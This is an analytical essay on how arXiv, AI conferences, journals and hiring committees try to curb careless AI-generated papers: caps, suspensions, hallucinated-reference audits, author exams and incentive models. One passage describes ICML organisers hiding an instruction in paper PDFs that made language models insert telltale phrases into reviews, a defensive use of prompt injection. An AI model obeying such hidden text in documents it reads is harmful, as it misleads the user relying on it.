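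On 31 October 2025, arXiv stopped posting computer science review articles and position papers unless the authors could prove that a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them (Singh, 2025). Reviews summarise other people's research and position papers argue for an opinion, so a language model can write either without producing new results. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Antoniak (2026) found that AI-generated text was more common in reviews than in other papers. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and they included almost six times as many AI-generated papers, by her estimate. The rule could therefore affect only about one AI-generated paper in seven. It could also halve the number of papers in the Computers and Society subfield.

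On 21 January 2026, arXiv began requiring people posting their first paper to have an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, a university email address was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions. An endorsement works like the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered, except that newcomers need contacts instead of money, so it shuts out honest people who know nobody in the field. The requirement can't have been very hard to meet, since most of the growth in mathematics papers up to September 2026 still came from an increase in the number of distinct authors, though some of them may have posted before.

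### The one-year suspension

Neither of these rules punished anyone. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors would lose access for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a language model's output. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include a hallucinated reference and a remark the model addressed to the author, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note asking the author to replace a table's made-up numbers with real ones. Dietterich argued that nobody can trust the rest of a paper that contains such evidence.

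This standard spares people who use AI heavily and check the results. It also means arXiv doesn't have to prove that AI wrote a paper or judge whether its conclusions are right. A detection program looks for suspect submissions, and readers can file complaints about papers already online, according to CERN Courier. If a moderator finds the evidence, a section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the suspension, as The Next Web explains. Authors can appeal, according to the research integrity campaigner Anna Abalkina in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but how an appeal works is less clear.

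All co-authors are normally responsible. Research Information reports that Dietterich cited arXiv's code of conduct, which makes each author responsible for the whole paper, however its contents were produced. This should make senior authors more careful, because a suspension applies to both the professor and the student whom readers would tend to blame.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier in July that listed authors share responsibility only if they all agreed to be authors. Someone who adds a colleague without asking can expect arXiv to report them to their university. When a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and punish that person, but may also suspend them. He said this had already happened several times, and that strangers had also submitted papers in a collaboration's name.

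Sigurðsson described milder rules for after the year-long suspension than the first announcement did. Dietterich had said that any later submission must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, and gave no end date. A blogger at Economist Writing Every Day pointed out that this amounted to a lifetime ban on using arXiv for preprints. In July, Sigurðsson said that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, that arXiv will require peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases", and that the requirement typically ends after three such papers.

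Under the May version, one hallucinated reference could delay every later paper in a young physicist's career by months. Under the July version, it leads to a year's absence and perhaps three delayed papers. The milder July version seems fairer for a first offence, but authors respond to the penalty they expect, and some have probably heard only of the May version.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers per calendar month. According to a summary on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit covers all fields together and includes rejected papers, but applies only to the person who submits. A separate limit of three submissions in progress at once dates from 2024. Boboris calls the new cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators used to restrain the occasional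 person who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, but it is no longer clear how much a person can plausibly write.

A cap can make other penalties work better, though it doesn't punish carelessness itself. In the earlier example, careless papers began to benefit an author only once there were eleven of them. Somebody submitting two a month needs half a year to submit that many, which gives readers time to find a flaw in the first few.

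Teams can get around the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit, and arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate, according to Avasthi (2026). Five people who put all their names on every paper can post ten a month and each list all ten on a CV, while someone who works alone can post only two. The cap therefore restricts single authors most, although their responsibility for a paper is clearest, and it gives people a reason to add a co-author who contributes only a submission slot.

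澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet, summarises a *Nature* report on reactions to the cap. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University thought it reasonable, since writing even two preprints a month is a lot of work. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland thought it too weak, because co-authors can take turns. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, allows one paper a week, about twice the rate. Its director, Philip Cohen, said there are sometimes good reasons to upload three papers at once, but that several in quick succession are usually a sign of AI slop.

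### Did any of this reduce slop?

Submissions still grew in the cap's first month. They rose 4% from September to 42,152 in October, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only 1%. Monthly submissions had risen by about a third between July and September, so growth might have been much faster without the cap, though it might also have slowed anyway.

The total number of submissions is a poor measure of the cap's effect. Gault (2026) quotes Dietterich as saying that relatively few authors submit a large number of low-quality papers. If so, the cap could remove many of the worst papers while the total keeps rising because more people submit one good paper each. To find out, arXiv would have to compare the number of submitters and the rejection rate before and after October. A shorter queue would also be a success, since the cap was meant to protect almost 300 volunteer moderators,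 who were handling about 1,000 papers a day in October, with nearly 4,000 waiting.

Even less is known about the suspension. 澎湃新闻 reports that arXiv banned a batch of authors in May but doesn't say how many, and arXiv doesn't appear to have published a number. This is a missed opportunity, because authors can't judge their risk without knowing how often arXiv suspends people.

The best evidence would be a fall in hallucinated references after May 2026. Two large audits provide a baseline. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some titles can't be found for innocent reasons, such as a garbled entry or an obscure source. The share that couldn't be found was steady until late 2022, so the researchers counted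 any later excess over that level as hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN.

Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accepted some of a language model's suggestions without looking them up. The papers that arXiv rejected had 4.5 times the rate of hallucinated references in accepted papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of all such references still got through moderation.

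The reported rate of one paper in 277 comes from the second audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) traces it to a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They scanned 2.47 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, according to an extract on beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025.

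The rise from there to one in 277 looks steeper than it was, because it compares the first seven weeks of 2026 with the average of a whole year. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gives the rate as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026, an increase of 11%.

The two audits differ widely on how common hallucinated references are in biomedicine. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample cite about 51 works each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers, more than 25 times what Topaz and colleagues found a few months later. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which most invented works presumably lack. They also estimated how many of their detections were correct but, as Practical Neurology notes, not how many fabrications they missed.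 Their figure is therefore almost certainly too low. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical estimate, and anything besides hallucination that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate it.

Both audits end before arXiv announced the suspension, so neither can show whether it worked. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' method on papers from late 2026 would help test this, especially if the results were compared with those from servers that have no such penalty, because better models may be reducing hallucinated references everywhere.

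For now, the audits mostly show that authors had little to fear before the penalties. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected, leaving about 45 of the 2,810 that anyone had acted on.

### What conferences did

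The big AI conferences have published more numbers than arXiv. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and rejected 779 without a full review, for various rule violations. It doesn't say how many of these had hallucinated references, only that such references partly explain the high number. Software compared each reference with several databases and a web search. At least three people then checked every paper it flagged, because the software often wrongly flagged references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Authors could also appeal.

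ICLR probably missed many cases. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 300 of the submissions and listed 50 papers with hallucinated references. At that rate, more than 3,000 submissions would have had them. The 300 may not have been typical, since GPTZero predicted it would find only hundreds. Some of the 50 had average ratings of 8 out of 10 from reviewers, who either hadn't checked the references or didn't think they mattered.

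The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) acted later in the process, after it had accepted papers for its 2026 conference. Final checks found citations to non-existent works in over 100 of them. Human experts confirmed each case, and ACL withdrew the acceptances, although some authors may already have booked their travel. Its executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. The problem had grown quickly. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at the association's main conferences in 2024 and 2025, and Tay notes that almost all were from 2025.

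Many conferences require each submission to supply a reviewer. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer they had supplied used AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers detected this. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. People then checked every match by hand. In total, they found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers that broke the rule.

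Agarwal and colleagues say the trick was easy to get around and people knew about it for almost the whole review period. Hundreds of reviewers still pasted the PDF into a chatbot. ICLR had also announced beforehand that it would penalise hallucinated references. Nobody can count the people these warnings deterred, but a known rule doesn't deter people who aren't paying attention, and they write a good deal of the slop.

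These penalties have two advantages over a damaged reputation. They come within months, and the organisers decide who is responsible without waiting for readers to work it out. But the loss is small. An author whose paper ACL rejected can correct the references and resubmit it, and someone who reads the published version years later may never learn of the rejection.

### Polished papers with nothing in them

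Authors can remove hallucinated references without becoming more careful. Tay lists more than half a dozen tools, many of them free, that compare a reference list with public databases and flag references that don't exist. An author who fears suspension can read all the cited papers, which might take a week, or run the list through a checker in a few minutes. The penalty is a reason to do either, and a careless author will choose the checker.

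Better search tools have the same effect. Several academic ones retrieve real papers, and a program then checks that each citation in the answer matches one of them. Tay tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none were invented, though seven looked suspicious because their records were faulty. The test was small, and hallucinated references kept increasing until at least early 2026 even though these tools already existed. Many researchers don't use them. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay cites, 41.5% said they copied references into their papers without checking them.

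Still, Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, predicts in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) that hallucinated references will disappear within a few years or even months. If he is right, arXiv will soon have far fewer people to suspend, and possibly almost none, even though the amount of slop could keep growing. A fall in hallucinated references will then be weak evidence that authors have become more careful.

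The remaining cases are harder to prove. A real reference may not support the sentence that cites it, and Zhao and colleagues think this is more common than invented references. Finding such cases means reading both papers, although some new tools try to do it automatically. Stephen Vainker, a teacher who has reported suspected hallucinations in education journals, describes articles with very polished, confident prose that are "totally empty of meaning". A moderator can reject an empty article but can't easily prove that its author deserves a year's suspension, because its references exist and plenty of people wrote empty articles before they had AI.

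arXiv could lower its standard of proof, but then it would punish more innocent people. AI-text detectors wouldn't settle the matter either, since they look for AI writing, which arXiv allows. Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv was testing moderation by language models but was far from using it. Sigurðsson says the main difficulty is the work of testing new tools and putting them into use, because they soon stop working as AI improves and authors adapt.

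The penalty still has some use. Invented references waste the time of anyone who tries to find them and can spread when other authors copy them, so it's worth removing them even from papers that are otherwise bad. Sigurðsson has also said that the aim is largely to stop newcomers and bad actors from repeatedly submitting egregious papers. A one-year suspension does that directly, even if it deters nobody else.

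### Too many cases, and the wrong people

Reese Richardson, who has investigated the citation trade, doubts that arXiv can enforce the suspension. It would have to judge thousands of cases a year and handle the appeals. If the 3.6-point increase that Zhao and colleagues measured still applied to September's submissions, about 1,450 papers that month would have contained hallucinated references. Spending an hour on each would occupy nine people full-time. Checking is slow because most alarms are false. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references.

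Richardson adds that if arXiv enforces the rule selectively, the risk may become too small to change anyone's behaviour. If arXiv suspended authors for only one offending paper in twenty, a suspension would have to do them at least twenty times as much harm as the paper did them good in order to deter them. That might be true for a physicist who posts everything on arXiv, but not for an occasional user who can post elsewhere. Abalkina replies that research has plenty of rules and too few ways to enforce them, so even imperfect enforcement is progress. She has a point, and automatic checks before submission would help more. If arXiv showed authors which references it couldn't find and asked them to correct or defend each one, it could reserve suspensions for people who insisted that an invented work was real.

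Abalkina also welcomes the suspension because she thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills. I expect mills to learn to run a reference checker before most students do, so mills may not remain the main target.

Those who get caught are more likely to be inexperienced. Zhao and colleagues found that last-named authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on similar papers. They had caught up in output by 2025, so they aren't all beginners who made a single mistake. But a year's suspension does more harm to a doctoral student who will soon need a job than to a tenured professor. Sholto David, who has exposed altered images in cancer research, worries about catching people out unfairly, "especially students", though he thinks arXiv's policy seems reasonable at first glance.

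Miller thinks the penalty is out of proportion. He compares a hallucinated reference to driving 3mph over the speed limit, and says that economics papers pass between many co-authors, so errors can get in without anyone being dishonest. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, replies that references are so easy to check that authors who don't bother can't be trusted with their data. Vainker calls a one-year ban lenient. Their argument is strongest for a paper with many invented references. A warning would probably teach the same lesson if a co-author added a single invented reference, among sixty, the night before a deadline.

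Innocent co-authors are a harder problem. Under ICML's rule, people lost a paper because a colleague had cheated on a review they never saw. arXiv's rule is easier to defend, because every co-author can at least read the reference list before submission. It would be fairer still if one author could take responsibility for the references and the others were suspended only for ignoring obvious signs, but then a team could give that job to whoever would be harmed least by a suspension.

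The cap affects people who have done nothing wrong. Avasthi gives the examples of a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work and a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Because rejections count towards the limit, authors may also hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down. Avasthi argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors, and that it should give priority to papers that come with their data, code and a record of how the authors used AI. Sigurðsson concedes that the cap delays some good papers, but Dietterich defends it on the grounds that the flood was already delaying them by days or weeks. For most people a cap of two a month is a minor nuisance, but Avasthi is right that arXiv hasn't said what would lead it to lift the cap.

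### Should colleagues share the penalty?

In Third Bit's *A Modest Proposal*, Greg Wilson suggests deliberately punishing uninvolved colleagues along with the offender. If anyone submits a paper or review containing AI slop that materially affects the results, he would have the publisher refuse new submissions from that person's entire department for twelve months.

Wilson draws on two precedents. American law in the 1970s made credit card companies bear the cost of fraud, which left them free to find the best way to prevent it. Some microlenders make a small group of borrowers responsible for one another's debts, so that neighbours put pressure on anyone who might not repay. Wilson thinks a department is the right size for shared responsibility, because its members know and have some influence over each other. Colleagues may notice that somebody has suddenly started producing a paper a week,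 long before a reader finds a flaw. This would raise *p* in the deterrence condition.

Wilson admits that innocent people would suffer, and that he hasn't worked out what to do about appeals or papers with authors from several departments. Another difficulty is that a doctoral student can't choose who else works in the department, whereas members of a borrowing group can usually choose whom to join. A barred department could also send its papers to other publishers, unless they all honoured the ban. A publisher that charges authors a fee would lose income from every department it barred, which would give it a reason not to look hard for slop. And someone would still have to show that the slop affected the results, which takes much more work than finding an invented reference.

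Shared penalties also give people a reason to protect the offender. India's national university ranking is due to mark down institutions with many retractions, and David fears that this will discourage universities from retracting their own researchers' bad work. A department facing a year's ban would be similarly tempted not to report bad papers. Wilson's plan would work better if it exempted departments that reported their own bad papers, because colleagues who noticed something wrong would then have a reason to speak up.

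## Would changing what is rewarded do more than attaching blame?

Penalties don't change people's reasons for writing careless papers. The editors of *Learning, Media and Technology*, who expected over 2,000 submissions in 2026, proposed remedies aimed mainly at individual authors. In *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, Belshaw (2026) called this "punching down" and thought the editors should have said more about publishers and the pressure to publish or perish. He would lower the gain *G* in the deterrence condition instead of raising the loss *L*.

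Lowering *G* works even if nobody ever finds the flaws. In the earlier example with a five-year delay, the expected loss was 0.94 and the gain was 1, so a slightly smaller reward would have deterred the author. The advantage over blame is greatest for thin papers that contain nothing false. If readers expose only one in fifty of them, the expected loss with the same delay is 0.19. Blame alone would deter their authors only if *L* were about 106 times the gain, which is more than most authors have to lose.

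A university that gave papers less weight in hiring would reduce the reward for careful papers too. A reform has to reduce the reward for careless work more than the reward for careful work. A change in hiring also can't influence people who aren't looking for an academic job. Singh reported that arXiv's surge came mainly from new submitters. Some were padding their CVs, and a change in hiring might reach them. Others acted in good faith after too much encouragement from a language model.

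### What universities have promised

Researchers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) in 2012, and more than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it. Signatories agree not to use a journal's impact factor to judge an individual paper or its author. DORA mainly targets journal prestige, so a committee could follow that recommendation and still judge researchers by how many papers they publish.

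The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research metrics published in *Nature* in 2015, goes further. (It is unrelated to the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics.) Its ten principles allow numbers to support expert judgement but not replace it. They include reading a researcher's work instead of relying on the h-index, letting researchers check the data about themselves, and revising indicators once people start gaming them.

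The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a European agreement in 2022. Its members promise to base assessment mainly on peer review, to recognise contributions other than papers, and to abandon "inappropriate uses" of the impact factor and the h-index. They decide for themselves which uses are inappropriate. Unlike DORA's signatories, they also commit to publish a plan and to finish reviewing their criteria within about five years, so the first deadlines fall in 2027.

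Little is known about whether any of this has changed who gets hired. In 2019 Erin McKiernan and colleagues published a study of promotion and tenure documents from universities in the United States and Canada. Of the research-intensive universities, 40% mentioned the impact factor or something close to it. Among all the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document, and none prohibited it. The study didn't compare signatories with other universities, and a written policy is only a rough guide to what a committee does. A better test would compare the publication lists of people hired before and after a university signed, and do the same for similar universities that didn't sign.

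Some people have changed their own practice without waiting for an institution. In *Throwback Thursday*, the machine-learning researcher Raffel writes that he tries to mostly ignore whether a paper has been published, and that he has hired students with no first-author publications. A supervisor who will work with a student for years has good reason to look beyond a publication list, but a panel with hundreds of applications has less time to do so.

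That is the main practical difficulty with all three statements, since they replace a quick measure with reading. Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman, in *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?*, concede that such reforms could add to the work of overloaded reviewers. Wouters and Waltman helped write the Leiden Manifesto, so they aren't hostile to the idea. The three researchers think countries that distribute money by publication count are in the most danger, because AI-written papers corrupt the count directly. Large peer-review exercises such as Britain's are also at serious risk, since panel members may secretly let AI write their assessments.

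Rushforth and colleagues are least worried about the Dutch system, in which a visiting panel discusses a department's self-evaluation with its members in person. The results don't directly determine funding, so departments gain little by cheating. For the same reason, the system can't help a government decide whom to fund or a university decide whom to hire.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) makes more specific suggestions, based on the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met in October. They recommend giving less credit for being first to prove a result when AI could have produced the argument with little work. They want departments to give more credit for clear exposition, good questions, maintaining shared software and turning a verified AI proof into something people can read. This would reduce *G* for the kind of paper that AI has made easy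 to produce. The report also suggests that applicants might submit communication statements or explanatory videos, but these would be easy to produce too, because a language model can write the statement or the video's script.

### Judging only a few works

In 2015 the philosopher Jennifer Whiting proposed that tenure and promotion committees consider only 50,000 to 80,000 words of each candidate's work, chosen by the candidate as their best. That is a book or three to five articles. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) reports that a working group of theoretical computer scientists made a similar proposal in September 2026, with a limit of three works per applicant.

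Under such a rule, a new paper helps only if it is better than the weakest one already on the list, so someone with three good papers gains nothing from twenty thin ones. Whiting mainly wanted to give academics more time for their families and other responsibilities, but the rule would also reduce reviewers' workload. Critics replied that the rule is unfair to people who do a lot of solid but not brilliant work. That is a real drawback in fields that need many routine measurements, though a committee could credit such work separately.

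Britain's national research assessments provide some evidence that researchers adjust to what assessors look at. The bibliometrician Henk Moed found in 2008 that British scientists wrote substantially more articles when the 1992 assessment asked for total publication counts. After the next assessment shifted the emphasis to quality, they gradually published more in highly cited journals instead. Moed also found that they later listed one another as co-authors on more papers without producing more papers in total, which is an easy way for everyone to have something good to submit.

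Authors could also write many papers and select the lucky ones. Suppose one careless paper in twenty happens to look excellent. An author who writes six has about a 0.2% chance of getting at least three that look excellent, while an author who writes sixty has a 58% chance. A limit of three works therefore removes the reward for a long list, but it still rewards making many attempts, and AI reduces the work each attempt takes.

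Close reading could stop this, and a limit makes close reading possible. A committee can manage thirty papers, three from each of ten finalists. But three from each of a hundred applicants is three hundred, so committees will probably still use something quicker to draw up the shortlist. If they use a publication count, the old incentive remains at the stage where most people are eliminated.

If a committee ignores everything outside the three chosen papers, it also ignores the candidate's bad ones. Someone with three careful papers and seventeen careless ones looks the same as someone who wrote only the three careful ones. A strict best-works rule therefore lowers *L* as well as *G*.

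### Caps and fees

A cap limits how many papers a person can submit or publish, regardless of how a committee judges them. In the most drastic version, which Brian Martinson suggested in *Nature* in 2017, each researcher would get a fixed number of words for a whole career, which would make people think hard before using any. Nobody has tried this, and no single body could enforce it.

Journals have tried yearly caps on each author's submissions. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) introduced one in July 2026. An author can submit three manuscripts per calendar year, but only two if editors reject both without sending them to reviewers. The lower limit is a small penalty for wasting editors' time. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) announced yearly quotas for each author in June.

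The editors' decisions at *Organization Science* illustrate why a cap on submissions might work. They invited revisions for 12% of the manuscripts with the least AI text and 3% of those with the most. If those rates held for any number of submissions, a careful author who submits three papers a year could expect 0.36 invitations, while someone who submits twenty AI-written ones could expect 0.6. A cap of three papers a year would reduce the second author's expected invitations to 0.09, because they could no longer make up for worse odds by submitting more.

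The obvious way round a journal's cap is to submit to a different journal. Other rules have their own gaps:

| Rule | What it discourages | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| JPART: three submissions a year | Many attempts at one journal | Send the rest elsewhere |
| ICLR 2027: at most one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors | Newcomers submitting in bulk | Add a qualified co-author who did little |
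| ICML 2026: an author's other submissions count as prior work | Slicing one study into several papers | Put different names on each slice |

About 20% of the submissions to ICLR's 2026 conference had no author who was reviewing for it. Only about 15% of those had a single author, so most of the people affected by the new limit already work in teams and would need just one more member to get around it. A cap that counts every listed author would make this harder, because lending your name to someone else's paper would count toward your own cap. arXiv's cap lacks this advantage because it counts only the submitter.

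Submission fees, which many economics and finance journals have charged for decades, discourage weak submissions. With a fee of $100 and the same success rates, a careful author would pay about $830 for each invitation to revise, and the author of AI-written papers about $3,300. That could deter someone who submits papers with little chance of success, but it wouldn't deter a paper mill, and it would exclude honest researchers without funding.

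A journal could instead take a deposit and return it unless the editor finds the paper careless. Careful authors would pay almost nothing. But the journal would earn money each time its editor found a paper careless, so somebody else should hold the deposits.

### Asking authors about their own papers

Caps and fees make careless papers less attractive to submit but don't identify them. A test of understanding is meant to find authors who can't explain what they submitted.

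Nihar Shah, a co-editor-in-chief of TMLR, informally tried talking to authors about their submissions in August 2026. According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he picked ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. He discussed the other seven papers with their authors, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. All ten submissions were eventually rejected.

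Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so the result doesn't show how common such authors are, only that a short conversation can reveal something that isn't visible in a polished manuscript. But an editor-in-chief can't hold thousands of these conversations.

Shah and colleagues therefore built an automated exam, described in *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár et al., 2026). An author uploads a paper and describes their part in it, and a language model writes questions about that part and grades the answers. Some questions ask the author to justify a choice that the paper doesn't explain, describe a realistic situation in which the method would fail, or explain what a concept means when the paper assumes readers know it. Others are multiple choice, and the author has to pick the one accurate statement about the paper from several false ones.

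They tested 31 researchers, mostly doctoral students, in Pittsburgh. Each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about a paper of their own and another 15 to answer eight about a paper by strangers, which they had received a day earlier. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the strangers' papers. A randomly chosen own-paper score is higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time. Participants could answer the multiple-choice questions by searching the text, so leaving those out raises this to 93%.

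Participants averaged only 50 on their own papers, partly because of the grading. Sixteen disagreed with some of it, and one protested about a rejected answer, "I made this up myself". Three got questions that only a co-author could have answered. Slow typing and weaker English may also have lowered some scores. At the best setting, the exam still misclassified about one in five authors as outsiders.

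That error rate matters a great deal if a journal tests everyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions come from people who don't understand their paper, and the exam catches all of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 honest ones, so nearly two thirds of those flagged would be honest. If editors first selected a suspicious group in which half the authors didn't understand their papers, only a sixth of those flagged would be honest. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces a similar policy. From January 2027, editors will ask some submitting authors to take the exam before full review. Payan and colleagues warn against treating a poor result as proof of a violation.

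Authors can study for the exam. One participant had an AI walk them through the unfamiliar paper and scored 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. But another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on a paper in their field, compared with 53.1 on their own. Participants received $30 whatever they scored, so they had little reason to prepare hard, whereas someone whose job depends on the result might study for two days.

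Even then, the exam would reduce the advantage of producing many papers. In the example based on Tao's figures, a careless paper takes a day and a careful one about three weeks. If each careless paper also required two days of study, someone could produce about seven in the time a careful one takes, instead of twenty. The author would also have read the paper, and might notice what is wrong with it.

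Someone can understand a paper without having checked it. As Payan and colleagues acknowledge, an expert can explain an experiment perfectly and still have skipped the controls or invented the data. The exam works best against people who submit papers they have never read, who produce the most obvious slop.

TMLR will also require each author to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits their wider research plans, and will publish the explanation once reviewing no longer has to be anonymous. A language model can write this explanation, although someone with fifty papers on unrelated subjects may find it hard to keep the explanations consistent. The journal will also expect more ambitious work. If a few generic prompts could produce a study, its editors will treat it as a class project and reject it. Rejecting these studies directly lowers *G* for the easiest papers, but the editors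 will have to keep raising the standard as models improve.

### A model of studying and hiring

Pal and Park model what happens when hiring committees use a test of understanding as well as a list of papers. There are three kinds of applicant. High-potential applicants can write many papers however they study. Medium-potential applicants can write many only if they rely on AI. Low-potential applicants have few papers and little understanding, and make no choices in the model.

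The high- and medium-potential applicants choose between deep study, which gives them a real understanding of their field, and shallow study with AI, which doesn't. Deep study takes more effort, especially for those of medium potential. Recruiters see only whether an applicant has many papers and passed a test, such as an interview, not how the applicant studied. Applicants with real understanding always pass the test, while those without it fail with probability τ, the accuracy of the test, and otherwise pass by luck.

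A recruiter gets *A* from hiring someone with many papers, *B* from hiring someone who understands the field, and *A* + *B* from hiring someone with both qualities. Rejecting an applicant is worth *r*, the value of the recruiter's other options. Pal and Park found five equilibria, meaning patterns of studying and hiring in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The last column below applies their formulas to a population in which 20% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 30% low, with a test accuracy of 0.9.

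| Who studies deeply | Whom recruiters hire | Share of hires who understand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | None hired |
| High-potential only | Those with many papers who pass | 80% |
| High- and medium-potential | Anyone who passes | 96% |
| Medium-potential only | Those with few papers who pass | 94% |
| Nobody | Anyone with many papers | 0% |

The last pattern arises when *A* is at least *r*, so that a long list of papers is reason enough to hire someone. It is then the only equilibrium. Recruiters hire productive applicants even if they fail the test, so nobody has a reason to study deeply, however accurate the test is.

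The second pattern is the closest to what many departments probably hope for. Let π_H and π_M be the shares of high- and medium-potential applicants. Recruiters hire all the high-potential applicants, who studied deeply, along with the medium-potential ones who studied shallowly and got lucky. The share of hires with real understanding is therefore

π_H / (π_H + (1 − τ) × π_M)

With an accuracy of 0.6, the share of hires who understand their field is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 50%. Raising the accuracy to 0.9 gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 80%. Recruiters hire the same number of people who understand their field in both cases. The better test only screens out more of the lucky ones, so recruiters hire 25% of applicants instead of 40%.

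Accuracy also affects whether deep study is worthwhile. A high-potential applicant who studies deeply is sure of the job, while one who doesn't still has a 1 − τ chance of getting it. Deep study is therefore worthwhile only if the extra effort is no more than τ times the value of the job. Applicants respond to how accurate they believe the test is, so a strict exam with a reputation for being easy won't change how they study.

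In the fourth pattern, which is strange but possible, recruiters assume that everyone with many papers relied on AI, and reject even those who pass the test. High-potential applicants can't avoid writing many papers, so they expect rejection and have no reason to study deeply, which makes the recruiters' assumption correct. Treating every long publication list as suspect could therefore punish the people a department wants.

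The first pattern, in which nobody studies deeply, sustains itself. Recruiters know that everyone who passed was lucky, so they ignore the result. An applicant who does study deeply also passes, but recruiters can't tell them from the lucky ones and don't hire them. This may happen even when recruiters value understanding highly, and one department can't change it alone. In Pal and Park's simulations, where people copy whatever is currently working for others, applicants and recruiters often settle into patterns without deep study even though better ones exist.

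AI may make this worse by letting talented people produce far more than anyone else. Pal and Park model this as an output worth 2*A*, which only high-potential applicants using AI can reach. Once *A* reaches half of *r*, recruiters hire for output alone, and the most talented applicants stop doing deep study. In the simulations, deep study was more common among these applicants when recruiters had committed in advance to rejecting anyone on volume alone, even when nobody was producing that much.

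In their model, Pal and Park treat publication caps as a way to lower *A* and interviews as a way to raise τ. Better interviews achieve nothing if *A* is too high, because recruiters ignore the results, and a cap leaves recruiters with little to go on if τ is too low.

The model treats understanding as all or nothing and assumes that working with AI never teaches anyone anything, which is clearly too pessimistic. It also assumes that everyone who understands the field passes the test. If a fifth of them failed, as in the greCAPTCHA study, the 80% in the example would fall to 76%, and deep study would be worthwhile only if its extra cost were at most 70% of the value of the job, instead of 90%. Papers in the model are never wrong, and nothing happens after the hiring decision, so it doesn't cover whether people who understand their field check their work, or whether fear of later exposure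 would make them do so.

### Judging the work whoever wrote it

Some editors would stop asking how a paper was written. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three requests in two months to review papers that he considered largely or substantially AI-written. Each journal required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. When he complained, the editors did nothing. Some said their publisher didn't allow them to enforce the rule.

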